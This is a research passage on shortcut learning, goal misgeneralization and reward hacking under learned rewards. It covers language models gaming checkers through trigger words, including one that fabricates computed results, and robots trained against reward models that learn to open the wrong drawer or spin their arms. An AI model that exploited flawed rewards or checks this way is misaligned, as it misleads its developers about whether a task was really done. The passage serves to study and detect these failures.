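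Adversarial images contain changes that are too slight for people to see but make a network misclassify the images. In their article on shortcut learning, Geirhos and colleagues attribute these errors at least partly to shortcuts, because the changes alter patterns that predict the label in ordinary images. An adversarial image therefore exposes a shortcut only if the altered pattern predicted the label in the training data. Otherwise, the error comes from some other weakness.

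An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward, which researchers call goal misgeneralization. The standard example is CoinRun, a video game where the agent must get past obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent often missed it and ran to the end. The reward was always for reaching the coin, so the shortcut was in the policy rather than the reward.

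The experiment needs a control because an agent running to the right will touch some coins by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the standard way got the coin in 59.13% of levels, and one that only cycled through three rightward moves got it in 55.50%. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Breaking the correlation helps here as well. The agent ignored the coin less often as Langosco and colleagues increased how often they placed it at random during training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) reports that modest variation can be enough. An agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere in the level.

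A robot that opens the wrong drawer might have learned the wrong goal from a correct reward, as the CoinRun agent did, or its reward might be wrong. Scoring the failed attempt with the reward model helps distinguish the two. A low score would mean that the reward was right and the policy had learned the wrong goal. Robometer's score of 0.61 means that the reward is at least part of the problem.

### Is every failure a shortcut?

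A sceptic could object that "shortcut" is just another name for failure under distribution shift. Under Geirhos and colleagues' definition, any accurate model that fails after a shift has used a shortcut. Once a model has failed, one can always label whatever it responded to as the cue and whatever people wanted as the intended feature. Geirhos and colleagues write that what counts as the intended rule is "clearly in the eye of the beholder".

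The remark about the beholder is less of a problem for robot rewards than for pictures of cats with elephant skin. In the drawer experiment, the instruction and a measurable success criterion settle what was intended. But the remark still applies to vague instructions. If a robot told to tidy a table puts everything in one box, people may disagree about whether a high score is wrong.

The charge of emptiness holds against the broad definition, which would also make the untextured mountain car a shortcut. The four conditions are narrower, and they lead to predictions that can fail. One prediction concerns the direction of the errors. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested it on robot policies in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*. During training, the policies saw one group of tasks only from the left and another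 only from the right. The researchers then swapped the sides. The basic policy never completed the task it was given, and its "shortcut degree", which measures how often a policy carries out the tasks that went with that camera side in training, was 0.73. A policy that was merely confused by the new combination should have failed in many different ways.

Their own method trains a policy to predict features that stay the same when the camera or the scenery changes. It raised success to 0.58 and lowered the shortcut degree to 0.05. If both numbers are shares of the same attempts, more than a third of the attempts still failed in ways that shortcuts don't explain.

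Direction alone can't settle every case. A model with no access to the intended feature, or no ability to use it, will also follow whatever cue remains. The effects of further training help to separate these explanations:

| Cause of the wrong score | Direction of the errors | More data of the same kind | Data with the correlation broken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shortcut | Toward the cue | Little help | Helps |
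| Missing evidence | Often toward a cue | No help | No help without a better view |
| Missing ability | Often toward a cue | Little help | Little help |
| Random label errors | None | Helps | No special benefit |
| Unfamiliar images | No consistent direction | Little help | Helps only if it makes the images familiar |

The shortcut explanation also predicts that the error grows as the correlation gets stronger, as it did when Zech and colleagues varied the pneumonia rates of two hospitals. None of the other explanations predicts this for a fixed set of test images. But the shortcut explanation alone doesn't predict which cue a model will use, which takes a further theory, such as Hermann and colleagues' account of predictivity and availability.

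### The link to reward hacking

Reward hacking means that an agent collects a high reward in a way its designers didn't intend. Geirhos and colleagues connected reward hacking to shortcut learning in 2020, with the example of an algorithm that paused Tetris to avoid losing. In their account, a reward function contains unexpected shortcuts and the agent takes them. This can happen even when an engineer writes the reward function by hand instead of training it.

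Later writers apply the idea to learned rewards. Deng and Yang (2024) quote a post in which Lilian Weng calls shortcut learning in classification closely related to reward hacking. They use the term "data-induced reward hacking" when a spurious correlation in the training data creates the loophole. Their main example is a text model that has learned to associate length with quality and so makes its answers longer instead of better.

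Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) produced the effect experimentally in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*. In some of their simple grid worlds, an agent walks to a goal while carrying a glass of water. The water ripples when the agent moves and settles when the agent stops. In attempts where the agent goes straight to the goal and stops there, calm water predicts success. A reward model can therefore learn to reward calm water, which an agent can produce by stopping anywhere.

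The researchers trained reward models on comparisons between recorded attempts and then trained agents on the resulting rewards. They ran each method five times per task, and its average result depended mainly on how many runs learned the wrong goal. In the version with lava, the standard method had a mean return of 8.7 with a spread of 12.8, while a new method that chose more informative comparisons had a mean of 17.7 with a spread of 2.0. The statistical evidence that the new method is better is fairly weak. But some runs learned the real goal, so the others didn't fail for lack of evidence or ability.

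## How training a policy on a wrong score changes the stakes

In the grid worlds with the glass of water, the agent could produce the cue itself, by stopping anywhere. No image classifier can do that. If a classifier relies on a shortcut and makes no other mistakes, its error rate is

P(error) = P(conflict) × P(it follows the cue, given a conflict),

and it has no influence on the first factor. A policy trained on a reward model with the same kind of shortcut does influence it, and training makes conflicts more common whenever they earn more than what the robot would have done instead.

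This is a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's law and Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the relevant version, in which a variable predicts something the agent wants as long as nobody disturbs it, but doesn't reliably cause it. An agent that acts on the variable can therefore do badly. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from language models. Suppose longer answers in the data tend to be better, but only because informative answers are long. A reward model may then learn to use length, and selecting answers by its score breaks the link between length and quality, producing longer answers that are no better.

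### Cues the agent can produce and cues it cannot

Not every cue allows this. Suppose a reward adds a term for the task state u and a term for an irrelevant cue v:

r = f(u) + g(v)

Let v be the brightness of the room, and suppose the robot can't change it. The average reward of a policy π is then E_π[f(u)] + E[g(v)]. The second term is the same for every policy, so the best policy under this reward is also the best policy under f alone. Sunny days still raise the scores, which slows learning because it is harder to tell which actions led to high scores.

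Brightness does more damage if its effect on the score isn't simply additive. For example, if the reward is zero in dim light whatever the robot does, the robot learns nothing from it in the evening. The oracle discriminator is the extreme case because it gave all of the agent's own images the same reward.

If v depends on the robot's actions, the second term becomes E_π[g(v)], and training raises it along with the first. Such cues include arm movement, an open drawer and a hand between the camera and the object. Whether a cue belongs in this group depends on the robot as well as the reward model. A mobile robot could change the lighting on an object by carrying it to a window, but an arm bolted to a table couldn't.

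The most controlled evidence on this distinction comes from language models, because experimenters can insert an error into an otherwise correct checker. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of imperfect checkers. Gupta and Joshi call a false positive exploitable when the policy can trigger it often enough for training to reinforce the behavior. Such errors can stall or ruin training even when they are rare at the start, while random errors mostly slow it down. This evidence is narrow, because 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model and most of the tasks were mathematical.

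In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on sums like 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Their checker was correct except that it also accepted any answer containing a chosen word. Gupta and Joshi report that the model got 85.6% of the sums right with a correct checker, 64.3% when the chosen word was "Certainly", and 0.6% when it was "python".

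The two trigger words led to different behaviour. With "Certainly", the model put the word at the start and then mostly calculated correctly. With "python", it wrote code for the sum, which it could not run, and made up the result. Egashira and colleagues explain the difference by how often the trigger appears before training and whether the answers containing it are better or worse than average. A common trigger that appears in bad answers makes performance collapse. A rare trigger that appears in bad answers tends to disappear, because correct answers also earn the reward. A trigger that appears in good answers can spread even if it starts out rare, and learning stalls once almost every answer earns full reward.

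In the drawer experiment, the robot sometimes opened the wrong drawer even before training against Robometer, so it didn't have to discover this error during training. If a reward model gives a high score to a covered camera but the robot never covers the camera, the robot may never learn to exploit the error.

The initial error rate is a poor guide to how much damage training on a wrong score will do. In another experiment, Egashira and colleagues made the checker accept wrong answers that were close to the correct one. They then halved the accepted range by keeping only the answers on one side of the correct one. This reduced false positives at the start of training but led to worse results, probably because the reward now pushed every answer in the same direction.

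Random errors do less harm because no action reliably produces them. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained a language model to write short programs and randomly inverted the test results. The model made a group of attempts at each problem, and an inversion applied to the whole group. With a fifth of the groups inverted, the average score late in training was within one percentage point of the 89.0% the model reached with correct results, although the uncertainty allows a loss of up to 2.9 points.

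This tolerance follows from how the errors affect the average update. Inverting the results for a whole group reverses its update. If this happens with probability p, the average update is 1 − 2p times the correct one, before a further adjustment that limits large updates. At p = 0.2 the factor is 0.6, so learning is slower but still in the right direction. Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with language models that judged the programs. The best score was then 87.1% with a large judge and 70.4% with a small one, compared with 90.0% with the real tests. The judges' errors probably depended on features of the programs, but there was only one run with each judge, and the judges differed in both how often they erred and what kinds of errors they made.

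### How much an error grows

For one common kind of training, it is possible to calculate which outcomes become more frequent. The policy starts as π₀, and training maximizes the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from π₀:

E_π[r(τ)] − β × E_π[log(π(τ)/π₀(τ))]

Here τ is a whole attempt, and π(τ) is the probability that the policy produces it. The second average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when π equals π₀ and grows as π moves away from π₀. A smaller β weakens the penalty, so 1/β measures the optimization pressure.

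At the best policy, shifting a little probability from one attempt to another can't bring any gain. This requires r(τ) − β log(π(τ)/π₀(τ)) to have the same value for every attempt. Solving for π gives

π(τ) ∝ π₀(τ) × exp(r(τ)/β).

Training multiplies the probability of each attempt by a factor that grows exponentially with its score, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The factor doesn't depend on the true outcome, so a failure and a success that both score 0.60 get the same boost.

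In an invented example, a robot succeeds in 15% of its attempts before training, acts on the wrong object in another 15%, and fails in other ways in the remaining 70%. The reward model scores every success at 0.65, every wrong-object failure at 0.60 and every other failure at 0.10. With 1/β = 2, the three factors are e^1.3 = 3.67, e^1.2 = 3.32 and e^0.2 = 1.22. Multiplying them by the starting shares gives 0.55, 0.50 and 0.85, which add up to 1.90. The new shares are 29% successes, 26% wrong-object failures and 45% other failures.

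The table shows this case at several levels of pressure, with a second case in which wrong-object failures score 0.70 instead of 0.60.

| 1/β | Successes (wrong object scores 0.60) | Wrong-object failures (0.60) | Successes (wrong object scores 0.70) | Wrong-object failures (0.70) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (before training) | 15% | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 29% | 26% | 27% | 30% |
| 7 | 55% | 39% | 40% | 56% |
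| 20 | 73% | 27% | 27% | 73% |

In the first case, the reward model ranks every success above every wrong-object failure, yet wrong-object failures become much more common at first. They score far higher than the other failures, which initially make up most of what the robot does. The share of wrong-object failures grows as long as their score is above the current policy's average. That average rises from 0.26 at the start to 0.60, the score of a wrong-object failure, when 1/β is about 7. Wrong-object failures then decline because most of the other outcomes are now successes, which score higher.

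In the second case, the success rate rises to about 40%, then falls as the pressure increases. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls this pattern "Goodharting", where optimizing a flawed reward improves behaviour up to some threshold, then makes it worse. The two cases differ by only 0.10 in one score. At 1/β = 2 they look nearly the same, so a short training run wouldn't show which one applies.

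Attempts with the same outcome usually get different scores, but under weak optimization pressure only their mean score matters. An outcome initially becomes more frequent exactly when its mean score exceeds the mean over all attempts. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derived this condition in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* for language models that agree with a user's false beliefs, and Luo and colleagues applied it to robots. Before training, attempts at the wrong drawer had a higher mean score than attempts overall, and training made them more frequent.

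Improving the reward model in one respect can therefore make the policy worse in another. Suppose an earlier version of the reward model in the first case had scored the other failures at 0.55 instead of 0.10. At 1/β = 2, wrong-object failures would have grown only from 15% to 16%, and successes to 17%. Learning to recognize the other failures makes the reward much more useful, but it also makes wrong-object failures grow faster, because their score is now far above the mean.

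Under strong optimization pressure (large 1/β), the highest scores within an outcome matter more than its average. Suppose one wrong-object failure in ten scores 0.87 and the rest score 0.57, which keeps the average at 0.60. At 1/β = 2, the result is almost the same as if every wrong-object failure scored 0.60. At 1/β = 20, wrong-object failures make up 89% of all attempts instead of 27%, and nearly all of them score 0.87. Comparing average scores would not reveal this problem.

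*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats a more extreme version, in which the measured value is the true value plus an error. If very large errors are common enough compared with very large true values, then among the top measurements, a higher measurement goes with a lower true value. This result doesn't apply directly to a reward that can't go above 1, but it supports the same caution about the highest scores.

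Shapira and colleagues also give an exact expression for the change in an outcome's share. If p is its share before training, the change is

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)/Z,

where m₁ and m₀ are the average values of exp(r/β) for attempts with and without the outcome, and Z is the average over all attempts. If the robot never makes an error before training, p is zero and so is the change. Real training is less restricted, because it adjusts the weights of a network and can create behaviour that the initial policy never showed. The formula is therefore most reliable for errors the robot already makes.

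### A reward that passes its test and fails as a target

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied rewards that were accurate on held-out data but still produced bad policies. Their reward models received lists of numbers, such as positions, joint angles and speeds, instead of images. The experiments therefore can't show which cues a visual reward would pick up. However, they avoid the complications of vision, and the experimenters knew which inputs were irrelevant.

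The researchers used three simulated tasks: moving the end of an arm to a target, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. For each task, they made recordings of varying quality by adding random actions to an expert policy, then used the task's true reward to label the better recording in each pair. Each reward model learned from 52,326 such comparisons and was tested on 1,770 comparisons between new recordings. The researchers trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward, with three runs of each.

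| | Reaching | Feeding | Scratching |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test accuracy of the learned reward | 96.6% | 97.6% | 92.8% |
| Success after training on the learned reward | 10% | 60% | 1% |
| Success after training on the true reward | 83% | 99% | 97% |
| Learned reward given to its own policy | 45.0 | 277.2 | 16.6 |
| Learned reward given to the true-reward policy | 3.4 | 124.0 | 10.3 |

The last two rows show that training worked but the learned reward was wrong. The learned reward gave higher scores to the policies trained on it than to the policy trained on the true reward, even though they were much worse. If training had just failed to find a good policy, the policy trained on the true reward would have scored higher.

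In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun. The learned reward correctly scored a folded arm below a successful reach, but it scored a folded arm much higher when the arm was spinning fast. In the recordings, high speed was weakly correlated with high reward, so the reward model had learned a small positive weight on speed. This made little difference on the recordings because speeds there were moderate. But a robot can spin much faster, and the small weight multiplied by a very large speed outweighed everything else in the reward.

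Tien and colleagues then removed the irrelevant inputs, such as joint angles and speeds, from the reward model. Performance in the reaching task improved drastically, and it fell almost in proportion to the number of these inputs they left in. In several experiments, the reward model's test accuracy didn't predict how good the policy would be. One reward model with a validation accuracy of 99.5% led to a worse policy than another with 98.5%.

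The reaching task is a good example of a shortcut that training makes worse, because the cue was irrelevant, the model was accurate on similar data, and removing the cue largely fixed the problem. The other two tasks are less clear. In the feeding task, the reward model learned to use the signed distance between spoon and mouth, so it scored a spoon behind the head higher than one at the mouth. In nearly all the recordings, the spoon approached from the front, where signed and absolute distance agree. Removing irrelevant inputs didn't help, because the spoon's position is relevant to feeding. Scratching still failed after the researchers removed irrelevant inputs and added data, but it improved greatly when they gave the model an input recording whether a scratch had occurred, so the failure looks more like a missing ability than a shortcut.

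When the reward model couldn't observe the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way, and success fell from 97% to 4%. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food. So performing a task may require less information than scoring it.

Noisy labels, including random mistakes in 10% of the comparisons, also made the learned rewards worse. These errors entered at a different stage from the random errors in the language model experiments, so the two sets of results need not conflict. In the programming experiments, each error was drawn afresh, so repeating a behaviour did not reproduce it. In these experiments, the errors were in the data used to train the reward model. Training turned them into a fixed reward, so a policy could find behaviours that the model scored wrongly and repeat them.

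When Tien and colleagues penalized the policy for leaving the training data, performance got even worse, even though the spinning arm was far outside that data. The penalty failed because it relied on a discriminator to estimate how far the policy had moved from the data, which gave the policy another learned score to exploit.

Luo and colleagues cite a theoretical result that fits these experiments. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025), Fluri, Lang and colleagues showed that low prediction error does not guarantee low regret after optimization, where regret is how far the trained policy falls short of the best possible one.

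A simple case shows how this can happen. Suppose there are finitely many outcomes, the policy can choose any of them, and it picks the one with the highest learned reward. Let d(x) be the share of outcome x in the test data, R(x) its true reward and r(x) its learned reward. The average error is

ε = Σ d(x) |r(x) − R(x)|.

If the policy picks the wrong outcome, the errors on that outcome and on the best one must add up to at least the regret. Each error counts toward ε only in proportion to the outcome's share of the data, so

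regret ≤ ε / d_min,

where d_min is the smaller of the two shares. With ε = 0.01, the regret is at most 0.1 if both outcomes make up at least a tenth of the data. If one of them makes up only a hundredth, the bound is 1, which guarantees nothing when rewards lie between 0 and 1. For an outcome that never appears in the data, such as an arm spinning at full speed, there is no bound. A low average error is therefore reassuring only if the data contain enough of everything the policy might end up doing.

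### False positives and false negatives

The harm described so far comes from rewards that score failures too high. Rewards can also score successes too low, but Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* that this does less harm. They studied agents in three games that give so few points that an agent rarely learns from the points alone. An expert wrote instructions for the intermediate steps, and a model based on CLIP or a similar network for video rewarded the agent when its recent images matched the current instruction.

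Adding these visual rewards made agents perform worse. In Minigrid, where an agent has to visit a series of objects, agents scored 24.9 with no added reward, 12.4 and 19.4 with two different visual rewards, and 55.5 with a reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. In Crafter, a survival game, the visual rewards lowered the score from 16.8 to 9.4 and 10.8. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent that was supposed to fetch a key earned rewards in many parts of the room, even for falling off a cliff.

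Huang and colleagues explain the asymmetry with a theorem. They treat the visual reward as an estimate h(s) of V*(s), the most reward an agent can still collect from situation s. If the estimates never exceed V*, there is an upper limit on how much they can mislead the agent. False negatives keep the estimates low, so the limit holds, but a single false positive can break the condition, and then the limit no longer applies. The false positive may still do little harm, but the theorem can't rule out great harm.

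They also ran a simulation to separate the effects of false negatives and false positives from the other weaknesses of visual rewards. They started with a correct reward computed from the game's internal state. In one version, they removed a percentage of the true rewards. In the other, they added a one-time reward, a tenth the size of a true one, to the same percentage of irrelevant situations. The false positives lowered the final score more, despite being smaller. But a game has many more irrelevant situations than true goals, so the same percentage produces more false positives than false negatives. The comparison shows that small false rewards can do a lot of damage, but not whether one false positive does more harm than one false negative.

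Work on language models gives some support for the asymmetry. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that varied the mix of errors while keeping the overall strength of the signal the same. Performance was 16.0 with mostly false negatives and 14.6 with mostly false positives, compared with 20.8 with a correct checker. Plesner and colleagues also varied the two error rates separately, but conclude that they can't tell from their design which kind of error is worse in general.

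The difference probably arises because a policy can often work around a false negative but has no reason to avoid a false positive. When Egashira and colleagues used a checker that rejected every answer in English, one of their models learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at the sums. If no available behaviour escapes the false negatives, however, the agent learns nothing. This happened in adversarial imitation, where the discriminators could recognize the agent by features it couldn't change. So false positives are the greater danger unless the agent can't produce the cue, in which case false negatives are.

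### Why filtering tolerates more errors than training

Besides training policies on learned scores, robot developers use them to filter demonstrations before training, rank candidate actions while the robot is working, and evaluate policies on generated video (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026, *No Free Checker*). These uses differ in how much they can increase the frequency of an error. If developers keep the top tenth of a collection, an outcome's share can grow at most tenfold. If they choose the best of N attempts, its share can grow at most N-fold, because it can be chosen only if at least one attempt shows it.

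| Use of the score | Largest possible increase in an outcome's share |
| --- | --- |
| Evaluating a fixed policy | None |
| Keeping the top tenth of recorded attempts | 10 times |
| Choosing the best of N attempts | N times |
| Training with a penalty, at 1/β = 20 and scores from 0.10 to 0.65 | About 60,000 times |
| Training without a penalty | No limit, and new outcomes can appear |

The share can't exceed 100%, so the larger limits matter only for rare errors. Suppose ten of 1,000 recorded attempts are wrong-object failures with very high scores, and 150 are successes that score above all other failures. The top 100 attempts then include at most ten failures, so a policy trained to imitate them will learn mostly from successes. Training a policy to maximise the same scores could make those failures the robot's usual behaviour.

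However, filtering is safe only when such errors are rare. In the invented example where wrong-object failures make up 15% of attempts and score 0.70, the top 15% would contain only these failures. Ranking actions during a task can also apply more selection pressure than the table suggests. Choosing the highest-scoring of four actions can make one action four times as likely, so over ten steps it can make a whole sequence 4¹⁰, or about a million, times as likely.

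Filtering also requires less of the scores because, as Liang and colleagues point out in their survey, it needs only the order of the attempts. In the invented example, the order stayed the same when the other failures scored 0.55 instead of 0.10, so a filter would have kept the same videos, but training would have produced quite different policies. This fits the survey's results for RoboReward, which filtered completed attempts well although it missed almost all setbacks. A reward that guides training moment by moment has to fall when the robot loses progress, and none of the evaluators in the survey met all the requirements for this use.

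A second advantage of filtering is that it can only select from what the robot has already done. In the reaching task, no recording showed an arm spinning as fast as the trained policy spun it, so no filter could have selected that behavior. Filtering loses this advantage when developers repeat it. If they keep the top tenth of attempts, train a policy to imitate them, record new attempts and filter again, each new policy may do things that the earlier recordings didn't contain. The largest possible increase also grows, from 10 times after one round to 1,000 times after three.

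## A robot experiment in which success and wrong-object errors rise together

In one of the invented cases above, light training made a robot succeed more often and also act on the wrong object more often. Luo and colleagues measured both increases in a simulator and on a real robot. Engineers usually trust a learned reward if it separates successes from failures and the robot's success rate rises during training. In the drawer experiment, Robometer passed both checks while the robot learned to open the wrong drawer.

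### Two tasks and a control

In the drawer task, the robot has to open the middle drawer, and the upper one starts partly open. A failed attempt counts as a wrong-object failure if the robot pulled the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out. In the stacking task, the robot has to put a bright red cube on a wooden block. A second cube, the decoy, lies nearby and is either blue or almost the same red. Stacking the decoy instead is a wrong-object failure. In both tasks, all remaining failures count as "other failures", and in most of them the robot achieves little.

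Luo and colleagues sorted the attempts using the simulator's record of where the drawers and cubes were. The reward models received only the instruction and eight frames from a separate camera. Robometer's reward was its estimated probability of success at the last frame. The second reward model, RoboReward-8B by Lee and colleagues, grades attempts from 1 to 5, and the experimenters rescaled these grades to run from 0 to 1. Both models were frozen, so training changed only the policy.

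The robot's movements came from diffusion policies, networks that take several steps to turn random noise into a short sequence of movements. Each training run used 5,040 attempts. The control runs used the same starting policy, algorithm and number of attempts, but rewarded true completion. For the drawer, this was the final opening of the middle drawer divided by the 54 mm needed for success, capped at 1. Without the control runs, an increase in wrong-drawer openings would be weak evidence about the reward, because any training might make a robot pull harder at whatever it touches.

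### More right drawers and more wrong ones

The starting policy had learned only from demonstrations. It succeeded in 17.2% of 512 simulated test attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. The table shows how training changed these rates, in percentage points. The last column counts every attempt that pulled the upper drawer more than 20 mm further, including successes.

| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong-object failures | Upper drawer pulled, any outcome |
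| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 | +15.7 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 | +14.7 |
| Robometer's published recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 | +15.0 |
| True completion (control) | +13.9 | +1.6 | +5.0 |

The figures for Robometer and the control are averages over five training runs each, and the others are averages over three. Wrong-object failures rose by between 9.2 and 13.5 points in every Robometer run, while the change in the control runs was between −0.4 and +4.1 points. Three more runs of each kind gave similar results. Across all eight runs of each kind, Robometer produced 8.3 points more wrong-object failures than the control, with a 95% interval from 5.0 to 11.6. Only the reward differed, so it must have caused the increase.

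The "published recipe" is the reward that Liang and colleagues, the developers of Robometer, designed for robots that practise on their own. The robot loses one point at every step, Robometer's progress estimate adds back up to one point, and the attempt ends once the estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6. In a separate set of recorded drawer attempts, this threshold would have ended 89% of the wrong-object failures but only 73% of the successes. It would also have ended the wrong-object failures earlier, at step 236 of 300 on average, compared with step 295 for the successes. A robot that opens the wrong drawer therefore loses fewer points to the step penalty than one that does the task.

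Luo and colleagues repeated the Robometer training from a different starting policy, with the drawers in another layout. The effect was smaller, with success rising by 8.4 points and wrong-object failures by 3.8. When the reward was true completion, success rose by 13.3 points and wrong-object failures fell by 1.6. This starting policy had already trained against both reward models.

The experimenters then ran the simulator-trained policies on a real arm without further training. The arm faced a cabinet that matched the simulated one in size and position. Each row of the next table covers 120 trials, and the trained policies come from three training runs per reward.

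| Policy on the real robot | Success | Wrong-object failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training against a reward | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained against Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on true completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |

After training against Robometer, the robot opened the middle drawer in 21 trials and only the wrong drawer in 29. The rate of wrong-object failures was 14.2 points higher in the Robometer runs than in the control runs. The interval is wide, from 4.2 to 25.0, but each of the three Robometer runs had more of these failures than any control run. There were too few trials to show whether the two rewards differ in success.

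### Why the reward model looks accurate

AUROC, called AUC in the pneumonia study, is the usual measure of how well a score separates successes from failures. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing would give 0.5. On the starting policy's 512 attempts, Robometer's AUROC was 0.850 against all failures, but against wrong-object failures alone it was 0.539, hardly better than guessing.

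Both numbers are correct, and the first is partly made of the second. To compute AUROC, one takes every pair of a success and a failure and counts how often the success scores higher. Each failure is either a wrong-object failure or some other failure, so the pairs fall into two groups, and the overall figure is their weighted average:

A(all failures) = λ × A(wrong-object) + (1 − λ) × A(other)

The weight λ is the share of failures that are wrong-object failures. The starting policy failed 424 times, and 72 of these were wrong-object failures, so λ is 0.17. Robometer's AUROC against the other failures was 0.914, which gives

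0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 = 0.850.

An engineer can't tell from Robometer's overall AUROC of 0.850 how the model treats wrong drawers, because that figure depends mostly on attempts in which the robot barely moved a drawer. The overall AUROC would still have been 0.76 if Robometer had scored every wrong-object failure above every success, and it would have been 0.93 if Robometer had scored them all below every success.

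With the other starting policy, wrong-object failures tended to score higher than successes. Luo and colleagues scored 20,992 attempts by that policy and by versions of it from various stages of training. The AUROC was 0.813 for successes against all failures but 0.372 for successes against wrong-object failures. In 13 of the 16 highest-scoring attempts, the robot opened the wrong drawer.

Training also changes the weight of wrong-object failures, which made up about a third of all failures after training against Robometer. If the two component figures stayed at 0.539 and 0.914, the overall AUROC on the new attempts would be about 0.79. The overall figure measured before training therefore overstates how well the reward model will judge later attempts.

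### Why a rising success rate is no reassurance

Lee and colleagues provide some evidence for the two usual checks. In simulation, a reward model's accuracy on new attempts correlated at 0.83 with the success of policies trained on it. When they used RoboReward-8B to train a real arm to pull out a drawer, success rose from 10% to 80%. This section's drawer experiment is consistent with both results, since success rose there too. But a success rate counts all failures alike, so it can't show that one kind is replacing another.

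A comparison of the same test layouts before and after training shows this replacement. With the second starting policy, 302 other failures turned into successes and 189 turned into wrong-object failures. Only 45 successes turned into wrong-object failures, and 50 wrong-object failures turned into successes. The robot was learning to open drawers, and part of that learning produced successes.

Across the eight Robometer runs from the first starting policy, success rose by 10.0 points, but about half of that increase came from attempts that opened the middle drawer and also pulled out the upper one. Successes that left the upper drawer alone rose by 4.8 points, compared with 10.8 in the control runs.

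Stopping early would have reduced both the gain in success and the rise in wrong-object failures. At the four stages that the experimenters tested with the second starting policy, success had risen by 1.1, 3.1, 6.2 and 8.4 points, and wrong-object failures by 0.7, 2.0, 2.7 and 3.8.

Success can also fall if the optimization pressure is high enough. In a simpler set-up, Luo and colleagues left the policy network unchanged and trained only a selector that chose one of 24 fixed noise inputs for it. In one run against Robometer, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64 attempts, while wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54. Tracking the success rate would have revealed this problem. The fully trained policies are more worrying in practice because the measures an engineer normally checks were all improving.

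### The attempts that a wrong-object failure replaces

The reweighting formula implies that, under light training, an outcome becomes more common if it scores higher on average than the attempts it can replace. Those attempts differ between the two tasks.

On the drawer task, a wrong-object failure can replace any other attempt, so its average score of 0.61 should be compared with the overall average of 0.32. In the simpler set-up, the growth in wrong-object failures had a correlation of 0.80 with the gap between the wrong-object score and the overall average, and 0.10 with the AUROC between successes and wrong-object failures. There were only five such runs, but the difference between the two correlations is large.

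Stacking works differently because of how the policy learned. Half of its 48 demonstrations stacked the target and half stacked the decoy, so it came to choose a cube mainly by position. When the experimenters swapped the two cubes, the policy mostly kept reaching for the same place and therefore stacked the other cube. Here a wrong-object failure takes the place of a success, and the comparison that matters is between stacks from the two positions. Robometer's average scores for the target and the near-red decoy were:

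| Stacked cube | Taken from the first position | Taken from the second position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Target | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Near-red decoy | 0.52 | 0.67 |

The score depended more on where the stacked cube started than on which cube it was. With the decoy in the second position, stacking the decoy earned 0.67 and stacking the target earned 0.55. With the cubes swapped, stacking the target earned 0.73 and stacking the decoy earned 0.52. Training should therefore favour whichever cube starts in the second position.

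Luo and colleagues wrote down these predictions before training, and both were right. With the decoy in the second position, training against Robometer raised wrong-object stacks from 20% to 69% of attempts, while training on true success eliminated them. With the cubes swapped, training against Robometer eliminated them too. In a third arrangement, the target was in the first position, and the decoy was near-red in half of the attempts and blue in the other half. Robometer gave blue stacks low scores, and the policy chooses the same position for both colours, so the researchers predicted that the policy would learn to take the target. Wrong-object stacks again fell to zero, even with the near-red decoy.

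### A check before training

The same reasoning gives a check that an engineer can make before any training:

1. Run the starting policy on the test layouts.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the reward model.
4. Flag the reward model if wrong-object failures have a higher average score than the attempts they compete with.

The check takes between 120 and 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for a single training run. Outside a simulator, a person has to label the videos, but only once. On the real robot's videos from before training, Robometer's scores averaged 0.59 for wrong-object failures and 0.10 for all attempts, so the check would have flagged Robometer there as well.

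The table shows seven of the nine cases in which Luo and colleagues applied the check. In the other two, they used a modified version of Robometer's reward, and the check correctly predicted no increase.

| Case | Wrong-object score | Score of competing attempts | Wrong-object failures, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drawer, Robometer* | 0.61 | 0.32 | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, RoboReward-8B | 0.95 | 0.79 | 14% → 26% |
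| Drawer, Robometer's recipe | 0.70 | 0.63 | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, second starting policy, Robometer* | 0.70 | 0.34 | 17% → 20% |
| Stacking, near-red decoy second | 0.67 | 0.55 | 20% → 69% |
| Stacking, near-red decoy first | 0.52 | 0.73 | 18% → 0% |
| Stacking, either decoy second | 0.45 | 0.67 | 18% → 0% |

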